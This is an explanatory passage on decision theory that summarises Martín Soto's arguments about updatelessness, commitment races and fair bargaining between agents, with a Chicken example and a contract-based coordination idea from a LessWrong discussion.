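Martín Soto argued in 2024 that being updateless does not by itself lead agents to a good bargain. An agent can be updateless about some facts but not others, and there are endless ways to divide them. The trade-off he described earlier, between responding well and avoiding exploitation, also applies to what an agent learns about other players. Even a rough guess about an opponent's incentives counts as learning, so an agent worried about exploitation may commit after almost no thought.

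Updating on every calculation but not on observations, the compromise discussed earlier, should let commitment races end reasonably. Soto replies that this compromise is attractive only if the other players adopt it too. Some players might prefer the advantage of ignoring what they could calculate, so choosing how updateless to be is itself a game with several equilibria.

In the discussion of Soto's argument, one participant proposed offering a fair deal and then resisting anyone who refuses it. In Chicken, the fair deal could be a coin flip to decide who swerves, so that each driver loses 0.5 on average. If the opponent has committed to going straight, the agent goes straight too with a probability just above 5%. The opponent then loses slightly more than 0.5 on average and would have done better to accept the coin flip. The agent loses about 1.45 on average by resisting, instead of the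 1 it would lose by always swerving. Soto doubts that this settles anything, because the other player may have a different idea of fairness and be just as ready to punish departures from it.

More intelligence need not help either. Soto points out that as a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Likewise, cleverer agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a larger share. He puts the probability below 50% that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and bargain without commitment races. He also doubts that evolution or competition would favour highly updateless agents, since they stake a great deal on their early beliefs. But agents that update may be exploited and lose much of what they have.

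A more constructive idea came up in a March 2026 LessWrong discussion of acausal trade, in which two parties that cannot communicate each do something the other wants because they expect the other to reason the same way. A commenter observed that choosing a policy updatelessly makes good use of existing coordination, such as that between an agent's possible selves, but doesn't create coordination between strangers. Agents could create it by signing a contract, meaning a computation that each of them allows to influence its behaviour. Signing would be an update on that computation, and the contract could then choose updatelessly for everyone who signed. Dai's program K, which cooperates only if both players turn themselves into K, is an early example. It works only if both players arrive at the same K, and two agents with different ideas of a fair bargain would probably write different contracts.
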